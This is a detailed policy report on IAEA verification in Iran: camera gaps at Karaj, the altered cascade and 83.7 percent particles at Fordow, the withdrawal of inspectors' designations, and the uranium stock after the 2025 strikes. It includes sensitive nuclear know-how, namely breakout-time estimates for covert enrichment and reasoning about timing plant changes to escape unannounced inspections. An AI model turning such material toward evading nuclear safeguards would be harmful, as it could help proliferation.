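On 9 June Grossi said the agency had three to four weeks to get its equipment running again. The gap at Karaj had already made a complete record impossible. The agency could still hope to judge whether Iran's figures for its rotors and bellows were consistent with its other information, including the stored recordings, but only if the recordings stayed under seal and the new interruption was short.

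Grossi told reporters that the figure was based on what the agency knew about Iran's facilities and production capacities, so "we can have some projections". If inspectors know the most that a workshop can make in a month, they can work out the most it could have made while the cameras were off, which is still a small number after a few weeks.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly it grows. Suppose inspectors know only that Iran makes between 50 and 150 centrifuges a month.

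| Time without cameras | Fewest made | Most made | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 46 | 138 | 92 |
| 6 months | 300 | 900 | 600 |
| 1 year | 600 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 3 years | 1,800 | 5,400 | 3,600 |

The uncertainty grows from little more than half of one 166-machine cascade after four weeks to more than seven cascades after a year. These estimates use invented production rates, since the agency has not published Iran's output. The Wall Street Journal's figure of 170 would mean roughly 50 to 70 a month at Karaj in the autumn of 2021.

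Counting the centrifuges afterwards does not solve the problem. The numbers have to satisfy this equation:

machines made = new machines found + machines scrapped + machines hidden

Inspectors need working cameras to know how many centrifuges Iran made and to calculate how many are hidden. Without them, if nothing was scrapped and inspectors find 600 new centrifuges after a year, Iran may have made 600 and hidden none, or made as many as 1,800 and hidden 1,200. Counting more installed machines raises the minimum Iran could have made but does not lower the maximum. If inspectors find 1,000, Iran could still have made 1,800 and hidden 800.

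Installation is also a poor guide to the rate of production. On 31 August 2022, Iran was running six cascades of IR-2m centrifuges at the Fuel Enrichment Plant and had begun to install four more. By 1 November it had completed nine more (IAEA). At roughly 170 machines each, those nine would hold about 1,500 centrifuges, around nine times the number that Karaj had reportedly made parts for in the autumn of 2021. Iran could have built the centrifuges that summer, taken them from the old store in Hall B or kept them somewhere since the previous year. Inspectors who saw them in the hall could not tell when or where Iran had made them.

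The projections became less reliable over time. A workshop can add machines or a second shift, and Iran could open another workshop without telling the agency. In November 2022 the agency said it could not rule out that activity since June had been at "significantly different" levels from those it had seen before. In the example, the maximum of 150 a month would no longer be certain either.

Grossi called missing the deadline "a fatal blow" to the nuclear deal. Governments trying to restore the deal would have needed to know how many centrifuges Iran had before agreeing on how many it should give up. But in September and again in November, after the deadline had passed, the agency was still explaining how it could rebuild part of the record if Iran returned to the deal.

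### How inspectors could have rebuilt part of the record

The agency would have started with the recordings made between 21 February 2021 and 8 June 2022. Inspectors would have had to confirm that these were complete and unaltered, then compare them with Iran's declarations. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) called this an "enormous task", with about a year and a half of video to review. There was no footage from Karaj for the second half of 2021.

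Iran would also have had to hand over all its related records, which could have helped inspectors account for the periods that no camera covered. Suppose each centrifuge needs one bearing. If a workshop's invoices show that it bought 2,000 bearings and its production log lists 1,400 centrifuges, it should have about 600 bearings left, minus any that staff scrapped. If it has none, inspectors have a reason to ask about unlisted centrifuges.

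Iran would have written and kept most of these records itself, which makes them weaker evidence. Someone hiding 300 centrifuges could delete them from the production log and destroy the matching invoices. Inspectors could look for signs of forgery by comparing the log with scrap records, machine maintenance records and foreign suppliers' accounts, and by interviewing the workshop staff separately. The agency said it would need additional measures to check the records, including those in the Additional Protocol.

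Finally, to set a new baseline, inspectors would have had to count everything again: centrifuges in cascades and in storage, spare rotors, bellows and broken machines. If the agency then restored the cameras and seals, it could have detected a centrifuge that went missing after the count. It still could not have found one that Iran had removed before the count and left out of its records.

In September 2022 the agency expected "considerable challenges" in restoring the record of centrifuge production, even if Iran supplied all its records and the recordings proved complete and accurate. Two months later it said a new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would be uncertain, and that the uncertainty would grow the longer the gap lasted. Reinstalling some of the cameras in 2023 did not restore the record, and by September 2025 the agency had concluded that it would not be able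 to do so (IAEA).

### How many centrifuges Iran has left

Just before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 125 full-sized cascades at its three established enrichment plants, containing more than 20,000 centrifuges. The agency could count these because its inspectors still visited the plants. The attacks destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025).

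That estimate does not cover centrifuges that were in crates, in a workshop or at an unknown site. The bombing also hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building at the Tehran research centre, and destroyed two buildings at Karaj. Satellite images can show that a roof has collapsed, but not how many rotors were under it or whether Iran had already moved them. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says some centrifuges likely survived.

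The attacks made the old gap in the record much more important. In the hypothetical example, 1,200 unrecorded machines would have added about 6 percent to the 20,000 that inspectors could see. If all the installed machines are now useless, those 1,200 could be nearly all the usable centrifuges Iran has left.

In November 2025 the board asked Grossi to report on Iran's centrifuge inventories. In June 2026 the agency replied that it "cannot provide any information" on the current inventory, or on whether Iran had stopped making, assembling and testing centrifuges (IAEA). It said this was because it had had no access to the workshops since February 2021. So the agency dates the loss from February 2021, when it could no longer see the camera recordings, although the cameras kept recording until June 2022.

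### Whether the gap makes a secret plant plausible

Grossi warned in June 2022 that Iran could make new centrifuges and divert them to unknown locations, according to The Iran Primer. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association expected the removal of the cameras to "fuel speculation" that Iran was doing something like this. The incomplete record makes such a diversion possible and hard to disprove, but it is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

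The enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025 adds to the concern. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex there, but the agency has never seen it and said in November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned", Reuters reported. Iran had told the agency only that it "intends to establish" the plant, which may have been empty when the bombing began. The agency has no production record to show how many centrifuges Iran could have sent there.

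However, a secret plant also needs uranium, which until June 2025 was much harder to obtain unnoticed than centrifuges. The table shows how long 1,200 of the old IR-1 centrifuges would need to produce one significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for a secret plant. It excludes the time needed to build and start the plant.

| Starting material | Time for 1,200 IR-1 centrifuges |
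|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 5.6 years |
| Uranium at 3.67 percent | about 1.5 years |
| Uranium at 60 percent | about 6 weeks |

More advanced centrifuges would shorten all three times, but the difference between the rows shows how much depended on the uranium accounts. While inspectors could still visit, they regularly weighed and sampled Iran's enriched uranium. In August 2022 they verified 36.5 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, stored at a fuel plant in Isfahan, all of it under the agency's seals or cameras. Iran could hardly have removed a significant quantity from its declared stock without inspectors noticing at one of their next checks.

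The slower route, from natural uranium, was less closely monitored. The agency had lost track of Iran's ore concentrate along with its centrifuges, so a few tonnes could have left a mill without a record. But Iran would also have had to hide a conversion plant, and keep the enrichment plant hidden from foreign intelligence agencies for years.

Some public evidence suggests that those agencies were watching. The Wall Street Journal's article on Karaj said there was no evidence that Iran was diverting centrifuges for covert work, according to Davenport. Its sources also gave an output figure for a workshop that inspectors could not enter, which suggests that at least one government had its own information about the work inside. But this evidence covers a known workshop over a few months of 2021, so it is little indication of whether anyone would have noticed a few hundred rotors leaving another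 workshop in 2023 or 2024.

Until June 2025, the missing centrifuge record did not by itself give Iran a quick secret route to a bomb, because inspectors were still checking its enriched uranium. They have been unable to check the uranium since. If Iran can still reach its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a hidden plant could now start from that material and would need only a small fraction of the centrifuges Iran could have built while the cameras were off.

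## The altered cascade and the 83.7 percent particles at Fordow

Seven months after the agency removed its JCPOA equipment, the safeguards agreement still allowed inspectors to visit Fordow, take samples and compare the pipes with the declared design. On 21 January 2023 they found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling the agency. Samples they took the next day contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60 percent.

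### The switch on 16 January

In November 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would connect two cascades at Fordow, each of 166 IR-6 centrifuges. According to the agency, the pair would enrich gas from 5 percent to 60 percent. Inspectors verified the connection on 22 November. Three days later the agency told Iran that it would inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.

Some of these inspections were unannounced, meaning they could take place within two hours of the agency notifying Iran. Inspectors made one on 16 January 2023, and Iran changed the connections later that day. At the next unannounced inspection, on 21 January, they found an arrangement "substantially different" from the declared one.

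According to the IAEA, Iran was still feeding in 5 percent gas to make 60 percent product, but the product now came out of the other cascade. That cascade's modified sub-headers, the pipes that carry gas to and from its centrifuges, made it easier to change how the cascade operated.

Britain, France and Germany called the timing "all the more concerning" in the UK Government's *Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement with Iran* (2023). Iran may have been counting on a few days without inspectors. Unannounced inspections work only if the operator can't predict them. If inspectors have a one in five chance of arriving on any given day, a one-day change has an 80 percent chance of escaping notice, and a ten-day change has an 11 percent chance. But if inspectors never return the day after a visit, the operator can make a one-day change then without being caught.

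Iran kept the new connections for months, and inspectors verified only on 6 June that it had restored the earlier arrangement (IAEA). An operator hiding a short run at a higher enrichment level would probably have restored the declared connections before the next inspection.

### Why Iran had to declare the connections

On 23 January the agency told Iran that changing the connections without notice was inconsistent with Article 45 of the safeguards agreement. Iran supplied updated design information two days later and a further update on 25 February.

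Inspectors use the design to decide where to take samples, which valves to seal and which cylinders to weigh. If the product starts leaving through a different pipe, a sample from the old pipe may reveal nothing about the product.

The connections also determine how far a plant can enrich uranium. An operator could send gas enriched to 60 percent through a cascade again and bring it to about 90 percent with little extra work. The hall would still contain the same centrifuges, so counting them would not reveal the change.

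### How environmental sampling works

Inspectors took the samples on 22 January, during their monthly verification, at the plant's product sampling point. When staff connect or disconnect equipment, traces of UF6 can escape. The gas reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, many of them about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Inspectors collect these particles by wiping surfaces with clean cotton cloths, which they seal in bags and send to a laboratory.

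Analysts there locate uranium particles on the cloth and measure them one at a time with a mass spectrometer. In one common method, a beam of ions knocks atoms off the particle. Some of these atoms are electrically charged, and the instrument sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply. Detectors count the atoms of each mass, which gives the share of U-235. Even a particle this small contains several billion uranium atoms, enough for a measurement.

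Measuring particles separately can reveal a rare one that would barely change the average. If a cloth held 1,000 equal particles enriched to 60 percent and one enriched to 83.7 percent, their average would be 60.02 percent.

Iran answered the agency's questions about the particles on 20 February, so the agency had the result of its analysis within 29 days of the sampling.

A particle shows how enriched the gas was where it escaped, but not when Iran enriched it or how much there was. One particle weighs a few trillionths of a gram, while a significant quantity at 83.7 percent is about 30 kg of uranium. The Associated Press wrote in *UN report says uranium particles enriched up to 83.7 percent found* (PBS, 2023) that the IAEA's report of only particles suggested Iran was not building a stockpile of uranium enriched above 60 percent.

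### Iran's explanation

In its letter of 20 February, Iran wrote that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred". It said these could have happened when it started producing uranium enriched to 60 percent at Fordow in November 2022, or when staff replaced a feed cylinder.

Both explanations are physically plausible. A running cascade constantly takes in feed and releases product. If the feed stops, or staff hold back the product during start-up, the gas stays in the centrifuges longer and they keep separating it, so the enrichment level at the product end rises.

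In theory, enrichment can rise sharply. Gas at 5 percent has one U-235 atom for every 19 of U-238, and gas at 60 percent has 1.5 for every one, so the pair of cascades normally raises the ratio about 28-fold. In an ideal cascade, withdrawing no product could eventually square that factor, to about 800. Reaching 83.7 percent from 5 percent requires a factor of only about 98, so partly or temporarily interrupting withdrawal could have been enough.

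There were also reasons to doubt Iran's explanation. When Iran first enriched to 60 percent at Natanz in April 2021, it attributed a reading of 63 percent to fluctuations, but the Fordow particles were almost 24 percentage points above the declared level. Inspectors found them six days after Iran had secretly changed the connections. In its letter, Iran gave two possible occasions instead of identifying one. Particles from an accident would also look the same as particles from a short, deliberate test.

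To find out whether Iran had collected such material, inspectors sampled the product cylinder on 26 February. It had been filling since November, and the uranium in it was still enriched to no more than 60 percent. On 13 February inspectors had verified 19.2 kg of UF6 from this production. If 1 kg of that had been at 83.7 percent and the rest at 60, the mixture would have been at about 61.2 percent. The 19.2 kg contained less than a third of a significant quantity, too little for a bomb at any enrichment level.

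But the gas could have gone elsewhere. Fordow also has cold traps, chilled vessels that freeze out gas dumped from the cascades, and staff could in principle have attached another cylinder. The agency therefore needed Iran's operating records and a full inventory of the plant.

Iran supplied operating data at meetings between 22 February and 19 March, and the IAEA compared the data with its own measurements. On 30 March the agency told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent with" the explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The agency reported this to its board on 31 May, adding that it had found no sign of Iran accumulating uranium enriched above 60 percent at Fordow.

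Inspectors carried out the annual inventory in late April and early May. By September the agency had "accepted" Iran's explanation, and the first results of the inventory gave no indication that Iran had diverted declared material (IAEA). The evidence against a hidden stock was therefore much stronger than the evidence that the enrichment was accidental.

### What an online monitor would have shown

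Fordow had no online enrichment monitor in January 2023. With the Oak Ridge calibration and a pressure of 40 torr, 60 percent gas would produce about 215 counts per second, and 83.7 percent gas about 300. Random variation in the measured enrichment over ten minutes would be only about 0.2 percentage points. Even one minute at 83.7 percent would have raised a ten-minute average from 60 percent to about 62.4 percent.

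The monitor would also have recorded when the enrichment level rose and for how long. Inspectors could then have checked whether the rise matched the start of production in November or a cylinder change, instead of relying so heavily on Iran's operating data. But the monitor would not have measured gas that bypassed its pipe. It also might not have revealed the new connections, because the declared product was enriched to 60 percent before and after the switch.

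| Check | Altered connections | Gas at 83.7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspection | Found after five days | Not visible without a sample |
| Swipe samples | No information | Found within 29 days of sampling, but with no date or quantity |
| Sample from the product cylinder | No information | No sign that Iran had collected it there |
| Online monitor | Perhaps a clue, if the product left its pipe | Time and duration, available at the next visit |

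The last row assumes that Iran would have let inspectors read the monitor. If Iran had applied the terms it set for the Natanz monitor in February 2021, a monitor at Fordow would have given inspectors no warning.

The IAEA told its board that the events at Fordow "clearly indicate" its ability to detect changes in Iran's plants "in a timely manner". The claim is fair for the altered connections, which inspectors found within five days. It is less convincing for the particles, because nobody outside Iran knew how much time had passed between the enrichment and the sampling.

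### The joint statement of March 2023

Grossi went to Tehran while the agency was still questioning Iran about the particles. On 4 March 2023 he and Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, agreed on a joint statement, which the IAEA published. Iran said it was ready to provide more information and access concerning the undeclared sites. Iran would also allow "further appropriate verification and monitoring activities" on a "voluntary basis", with a technical meeting to settle the details. The statement did not mention cameras, enrichment monitors or deadlines.

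Grossi said more specifically that Iran had pledged to restore cameras and other monitoring equipment and to allow more inspections at Fordow, according to PBS's *Head of UN nuclear watchdog says Iran pledges more access for inspectors* (2023). In World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA in monitoring breakthrough*, he called the measures a "tourniquet on the bleeding of information". But the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency* reports that an Iranian official, Kamalvandi, suggested Iran would install no new cameras and do nothing contrary to the law of December 2020.

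Officials agreed on some of the details in Tehran on 14 March. By early September, according to the IAEA, Iran had allowed only part of what the agency wanted.

| Equipment | Position in early September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Enrichment monitors at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant | Installed in late April and early May, but not yet commissioned |
| Cameras at centrifuge workshops in Isfahan | Installed on 2 and 3 May, but Iran withheld the recordings |
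| Cameras at another location that made centrifuge parts | Iran refused |
| Monitoring of stored centrifuges, ore concentrate and heavy water | Not restored |

Early data showed that the new enrichment monitors generally worked, but the agency was still discussing technical adjustments and changes to operating procedures with Iran before it could commission them.

At the Isfahan workshops, Iran repeated the arrangement of 2021. The agency asked to service the cameras in mid-August, after its standard three-month interval, but Iran did not reply. Inspectors serviced them on 2 September and left the recordings there under Iranian and agency seals.

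The agency also asked for the recordings from 2021 and 2022 to help establish how many rotors and bellows Iran already had. Iran replied on 7 June that neither the old recordings nor the new ones "currently" fell under the joint statement. The statement's vague wording made this hard to refute.

Talks in August brought no progress, and in September Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. By early 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security judged in its *Analysis of the IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) that implementation of the joint statement "may have failed".

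### More inspections at Fordow

Iran was more willing to accept additional inspections at Fordow. It agreed to an increase on 23 February 2023, before Grossi's visit, and to another in December 2024, after a change that sharply raised the plant's output.

On 2 December 2024 Iran notified the agency that it would feed the two IR-6 cascades with 20 percent gas instead of 5 percent. The agency asked it to wait until additional safeguards were in place, but Iran started on 5 December. In its reply, published in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), Iran argued that the change was not significant because the product's enrichment level, the number of cascades and their capacity stayed the same. It also said the agency had withdrawn its request after hearing Iran's explanation.

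The richer feed made a large difference because it needed much less enrichment to reach 60 percent. About 5 percent of the uranium becomes 60 percent product when the feed is enriched to 5 percent and the tails are 2 percent, compared with about 30 percent when the feed is enriched to 20 percent and the tails are about 3 percent. Fordow's expected output rose from 4.7 to 34 kg a month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Ramps Up Nuclear Program Ahead of Trump’s Return*.

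The new rate cut the time Fordow needed to produce a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 60 percent from about nine months to little more than five weeks. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2026), so monthly checks now left almost no margin.

Albright and Burkhard, in *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran*, accused Iran of creating a capacity to make weapon-grade uranium "under the guise" of producing 60 percent material. The agency's stated concern was narrower, namely that it be able to give timely assurance that Iran was not enriching above the declared level or diverting material. Iran objected that the suggestion of misuse was hypothetical.

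Even so, Iran agreed within a week to more frequent and intensive checks, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*. Eslami called the increase natural given the larger capacity, according to Dawn's *Iran confirms increase in IAEA nuclear inspections*.

The IAEA reported that by late May 2025 its inspectors had verified all 432.3 kg of UF6 enriched to 60 percent that Fordow had produced since November 2022, enough for about seven significant quantities. Inspectors checked the plant's cascades on 28 May. Sixteen days later the bombing began and the agency stopped its inspections.

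## How Iran restricted and pressured individual inspectors

In January 2023, inspectors discovered altered pipe connections at Fordow, which they could recognise only because they knew how the pipes should have looked. Eight months later, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. The safeguards agreement allowed Iran to do this, and inspections continued without them.

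### How designation works

Iran must accept each agency inspector by name before that person can work there, a step called designation. Under the safeguards agreement, the director general sends Iran the candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and Iran has 30 days to reply. Iran must then grant any visa the inspector needs "as quickly as possible". Before an announced inspection, the agency tells Iran which designated inspectors are coming.

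Iran may object to an inspector when the agency proposes one or at any time afterwards, and the agreement does not require it to give a reason. The agency must then propose someone else. The only specific limit is in Article 9. If Iran repeatedly refuses inspectors and this would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the board, which considers "appropriate action". The article does not specify how many refusals count as repeated or what action is appropriate.

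A host country has reason to want such a veto, because inspectors see industrial secrets and one of them might be working for a foreign intelligence service. But the veto also lets the host remove inspectors because they do their job well.

Under the JCPOA, Iran promised to issue long-term visas and accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors. It also said it would generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which included France and Germany but not the United States. The pool of designated inspectors was much larger than the staff in Iran on any one day, because inspectors rotate and have different specialities. The deal set no target for inspectors' experience.

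### The inspector stopped at Natanz in 2019

On 28 October 2019, guards at Natanz stopped an inspector at the entrance, where they check visitors for traces of nitrates. Nitrates are common in fertiliser and can be used in explosives. Gharib Abadi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said the alarm went off repeatedly and only for her. He said she went to the toilet while waiting for a woman to search her, and no longer tested positive when she came back. The Times of Israel's *IAEA disputes Iran claim that inspector tested positive for explosives* (2019) reports that Iranian staff took samples from the toilet and seized her handbag. According to Middle East Eye, an Iranian memo to the agency's member states alleges that she "sneaked out".

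Iran refused the inspector entry and cancelled her accreditation. Diplomats said it had also held her briefly and taken her travel documents, which some of them called harassment (Ynet's *Iran briefly held IAEA inspector, seized travel documents*). Gharib Abadi denied that Iran had detained her. Cornel Feruta, the agency's acting director general, said that preventing an inspector from leaving a country was "not acceptable and should not occur" (SpaceWar's *Iran's treatment of nuclear inspector not acceptable*). The agency rejected Iran's description of the incident but did not publish its own.

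The public evidence is not enough to establish what happened at the gate. Neither side published a laboratory result, and if the inspector had washed nitrates off her hands, the second test would have been negative whether the nitrates came from fertiliser or a bomb. Iran had some reason to be cautious, since saboteurs had attacked its nuclear industry before.

Iran's alleged seizure of her travel documents is harder to defend, because keeping her out was enough to protect the plant and the safeguards agreement entitles inspectors to the agency's usual privileges and immunities.

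The incident came up at a special board meeting on 7 November, which Feruta had called to report on safeguards in Iran. Jackie Wolcott, the US ambassador, called the treatment of the inspector an "outrageous provocation". *U.S. Statement on Safeguards Matters in Iran* (Wolcott, 2019) described the meeting as unprecedented.

Inspections continued, and Iran said an agency official was at Fordow when it began feeding gas into the centrifuges that same day. But the treatment of inspectors remained a problem, and the agency raised it with the board again two years later (IAEA, 2021).

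### The withdrawals of September 2023

On 16 September 2023, Iran told the agency that it was withdrawing the designations of several inspectors. It had withdrawn another inspector's designation shortly before. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said the decision removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". A diplomatic source told AFP that the measure affected eight inspectors, including French and German nationals (SpaceWar).

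Iran's foreign ministry said it was responding to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). On 4 October, Eslami said the inspectors came from three European countries that regularly showed "harsh political behaviors", and that Iran had removed those countries' inspectors from the list. Unlike in 2019, Iran's stated reason was the conduct of governments, not of the inspectors.

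Grossi called this link "extreme and unjustified" because it made the agency's technical work depend on what its member states said about Iran (IAEA). The United States, Britain, France and Germany also condemned the withdrawals in their *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2023).

The inspectors Iran removed were among those best able to notice changes like the one at Fordow. Iran may therefore have had a second motive for removing them, but there is no public evidence that the Fordow findings influenced the decision.

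### What the agency lost

If eight inspectors made up a third of the core group, it had about 24 members. Those eight were only about 6 percent of a pool of 130 to 150. Iran could therefore remove a large share of the specialists while hardly changing the size of the pool, for which the JCPOA had set a target.

The agency's figures show that routine work continued. Inspectors checked the Fuel Enrichment Plant on 21 October, Fordow on 7 November and the pilot plant on 8 November. On 28 October they verified all 63.3 kg of UF6 enriched to 60 percent that Fordow had produced since November 2022, and all 145.7 kg that the pilot plant had produced since April 2021 (IAEA).

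A less experienced inspector can weigh and sample cylinders because these tasks follow set procedures. Noticing an unusual valve, or an implausible explanation from the operator, depends much more on having worked in the same halls before. Another diplomatic source told AFP that the barred inspectors had "rare expertise and knowledge of the locations".

There would also have been fewer specialists to share the work. Suppose each of the 24 spent 60 days a year in Iran. On average, about four would be in the country at any time. Without the eight, the average would fall to between two and three, unless the other 16 each spent 90 days there. Having fewer specialists in the country would make it harder to staff extra or unannounced inspections at several plants.

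Iran could accept a replacement within 30 days, but a new inspector might need years to know the plants as well as the previous one did. The withdrawals may also have put pressure on the inspectors who stayed. A German inspector could lose access because of a speech by the German government, and any inspector might worry about losing access for asking awkward questions.

Grossi called the barring a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, according to The Star's *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work* (2023). The agency's November 2023 reports do not give a figure for the damage, such as the number of inspections it had to shorten or cancel. An inspection that misses something because nobody present recognised it also looks the same in the statistics as one that found nothing wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot measure the loss of expertise, though it is plausible and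 probably serious.

### Iran's legal right and the agency's remedies

Iran said the withdrawals were within its rights, and Grossi accepted that the agreement "formally permitted" them. But he objected to Iran's use of that right, which he called unprecedented.

Iran had barred inspectors before, however. In January 2007, weeks after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it, Iran turned away 38. In 2010 it barred two more, accusing them of false reporting. Grossi may have meant that Iran had never removed so much of the experienced core group at once, or had never cited nationality so openly.

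The agency had a better argument about the effect of Iran's objections. The safeguards agreement requires Iran to cooperate and to take the steps inspectors need to work effectively. If the right to object to inspectors had no limits, a state could remove every competent inspector, one at a time, without breaking the agreement.

On 31 October 2023 Grossi asked Eslami to reconsider. He wrote that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections as described in Article 9. Eslami replied on 15 November that this claim was "not compelling" and had no legal basis, but added that he was "exploring possibilities" to address the request.

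Grossi had several ways to respond, all of them weak:

- **Replacements.** The agency could propose other inspectors, but Iran could object to them too.
- **Referral to the board.** Grossi would have had to show repeated refusals that impeded inspections, while his own reports showed inspectors visiting every enrichment plant. The board took no action against Iran that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.
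- **Arbitration.** Either side could take a dispute about the agreement to three arbitrators, whose decision would be binding. The agency does not appear to have tried this. The arbitrators would have had to weigh Iran's general duty to cooperate against its explicit right to object.
- **Report to the Security Council.** The board could make one if it found that the agency was unable to verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. That would have been hard to argue while inspectors were still weighing the uranium.

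In June 2024 the board called on Iran to "reverse its withdrawal of the designations" (IAEA (2025)). In November 2024 Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, which Grossi welcomed (IAEA (2024)). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) notes that none of the four could be someone Iran had already removed. Western governments pointed out that Iran had still not agreed to reverse the withdrawal (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2024)).

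Iran had promised only to consider the four new inspectors. Accepting all of them would have replaced half of the eight that AFP's source said Iran had barred, but the agency would still have lost the barred inspectors' knowledge.

### Accusations of leaks and spying

The safeguards agreement forbids the agency to publish information from inspections or pass it to any state. However, the agency may give its board specific information as far as the agency's work requires it. The board consists of 35 governments, including the United States, so information can reach Iran's opponents without anyone breaking the rules.

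In 2014, long before the bombing, Iran complained that an agency report contained "numerous confidential technical details" that the agency should not have published (IRNA (2014)). Confidential reports also reach the press, as when AFP quoted the November 2023 report on the barred inspectors while it was still confidential.

These examples support Iran's complaint that the agency and its member states do not keep everything secret, but they do not show that inspectors spied for anyone. The reports mostly give numbers of cascades and amounts of uranium. A government planning an air strike would also want to know how deep the halls are and where the ventilation shafts run, and it has its own satellites and agents to gather intelligence.

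After the June 2025 strikes, Iran accused the agency of supplying information that Israel and the United States used. Iran presented no evidence, according to the Arms Control Association. In a letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran also accused Grossi personally of failing in his duties despite its repeated warnings about the threat of attack.

In 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the UN secretary-general accusing Grossi of disclosing confidential information in an interview that March. He said Iran's enemies could use the information for further attacks (APA). The letter, which Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) published, also protested against attacks on the Bushehr power station, a site under safeguards.

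In June 2025 Grossi said the agency had established that confidential agency documents had been in the hands of the Iranian authorities, in a case dating back some years. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022 that Iranian officials used such documents to prepare cover stories for past nuclear work. If so, Iran knew some of what the inspectors suspected before they asked about it. That would be a serious advantage, because inspectors often test a state's honesty by asking questions they can already partly answer.

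### Threats in 2025

During and after the June 2025 war, Iranian accusations against Grossi turned into threats. Ali Larijani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, wrote that Iran would settle accounts with him after the war. The hardline newspaper Kayhan called for Iran to try him as an Israeli spy and execute him if he came to the country. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats. Iran's ambassador to the UN, Amir Saeid Iravani, denied that Grossi or the inspectors were in any danger.

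Inspectors work in Iran for weeks at a time and depend on its government for protection. After the public calls for their director's execution, they had reason to doubt that their legal immunity would keep them safe, even though Kayhan could not order an arrest and Iravani's denial was the more official statement.

In early July a new law suspended Iran's cooperation with the agency, and the last inspectors left. The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* warned that this made much of the knowledge they had gained over years on site obsolete. The agency had lost part of its expertise in 2023 but kept access to the plants, whereas now even the inspectors Iran had accepted could not use their expertise.

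### The US reward offer of 2026

On 6 November 2026 the US State Department offered up to $20 million, and possibly relocation, for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The offer covers information on facilities, equipment, scientists and other personnel, and the movement of any of these, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran*.

Araghchi protested against the US reward offer in a letter dated 10 November to the UN secretary-general, the president of the Security Council and Grossi. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026), quotes him asking all three to condemn "this repugnant announcement explicitly and unequivocally". He argued that the offer encouraged espionage, put scientists at risk and could weaken confidence in safeguards. He also asked Grossi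 to protect information from inspections and take the matter to the board, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026).

Araghchi's fear for the scientists is understandable, since attackers have killed Iranian nuclear scientists before. The money could also tempt anyone who knows the sites, including current or former agency staff. But the offer came from the US government and is not evidence that the agency has leaked anything. If inspectors were already giving the United States the information it wanted, it would have less reason to pay for tips.

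On 18 November Iran cited the reward again in a statement to the agency's member states. It said there was no "solid guarantee" that information from inspections, which the United States would receive as a board member, "would not be used for further attacks" (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

This objection is harder to answer than the charge of spying, because it applies even if no inspector leaks anything. The agency could give the board less detail, for example by reporting how much uranium it had verified but not where. Governments would then have less evidence of whether Iran was meeting its obligations, and Iran would still have to trust the agency's staff with the locations.

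## Accounting for the enriched uranium after the strikes of June 2025

The agency's last figure for Iran's enriched uranium stock is 9,874.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attacks. That is nearly 49 times the JCPOA limit. Iran had enriched 440.9 kg of it to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors used to check that material every month, but by December 2026 they had not seen it for almost 18 months.

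### The balance on 13 June 2025

The amounts below come from the IAEA. The right-hand column shows how much U-235 each part of the stock would contain if all of it were at the top of its range.

| Material | Uranium (kg) | U-235 at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| UF6 enriched up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 | 47.8 |
| UF6 enriched up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 | 301.2 |
| UF6 enriched up to 20 percent | 184.1 | 36.8 |
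| UF6 enriched up to 60 percent | 440.9 | 264.5 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 | not published |
| Total | 9,874.9 | |

The uranium enriched to 60 percent alone amounted to about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg of U-235 each. Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

The 5 percent material contained slightly more U-235 than the 60 percent material, but it is much less useful for producing 90 percent uranium quickly, because each significant quantity would take more than ten times as much enrichment work. About 580 kg of it would yield one significant quantity at 90 percent, so the whole 6,024.4 kg could yield about ten.

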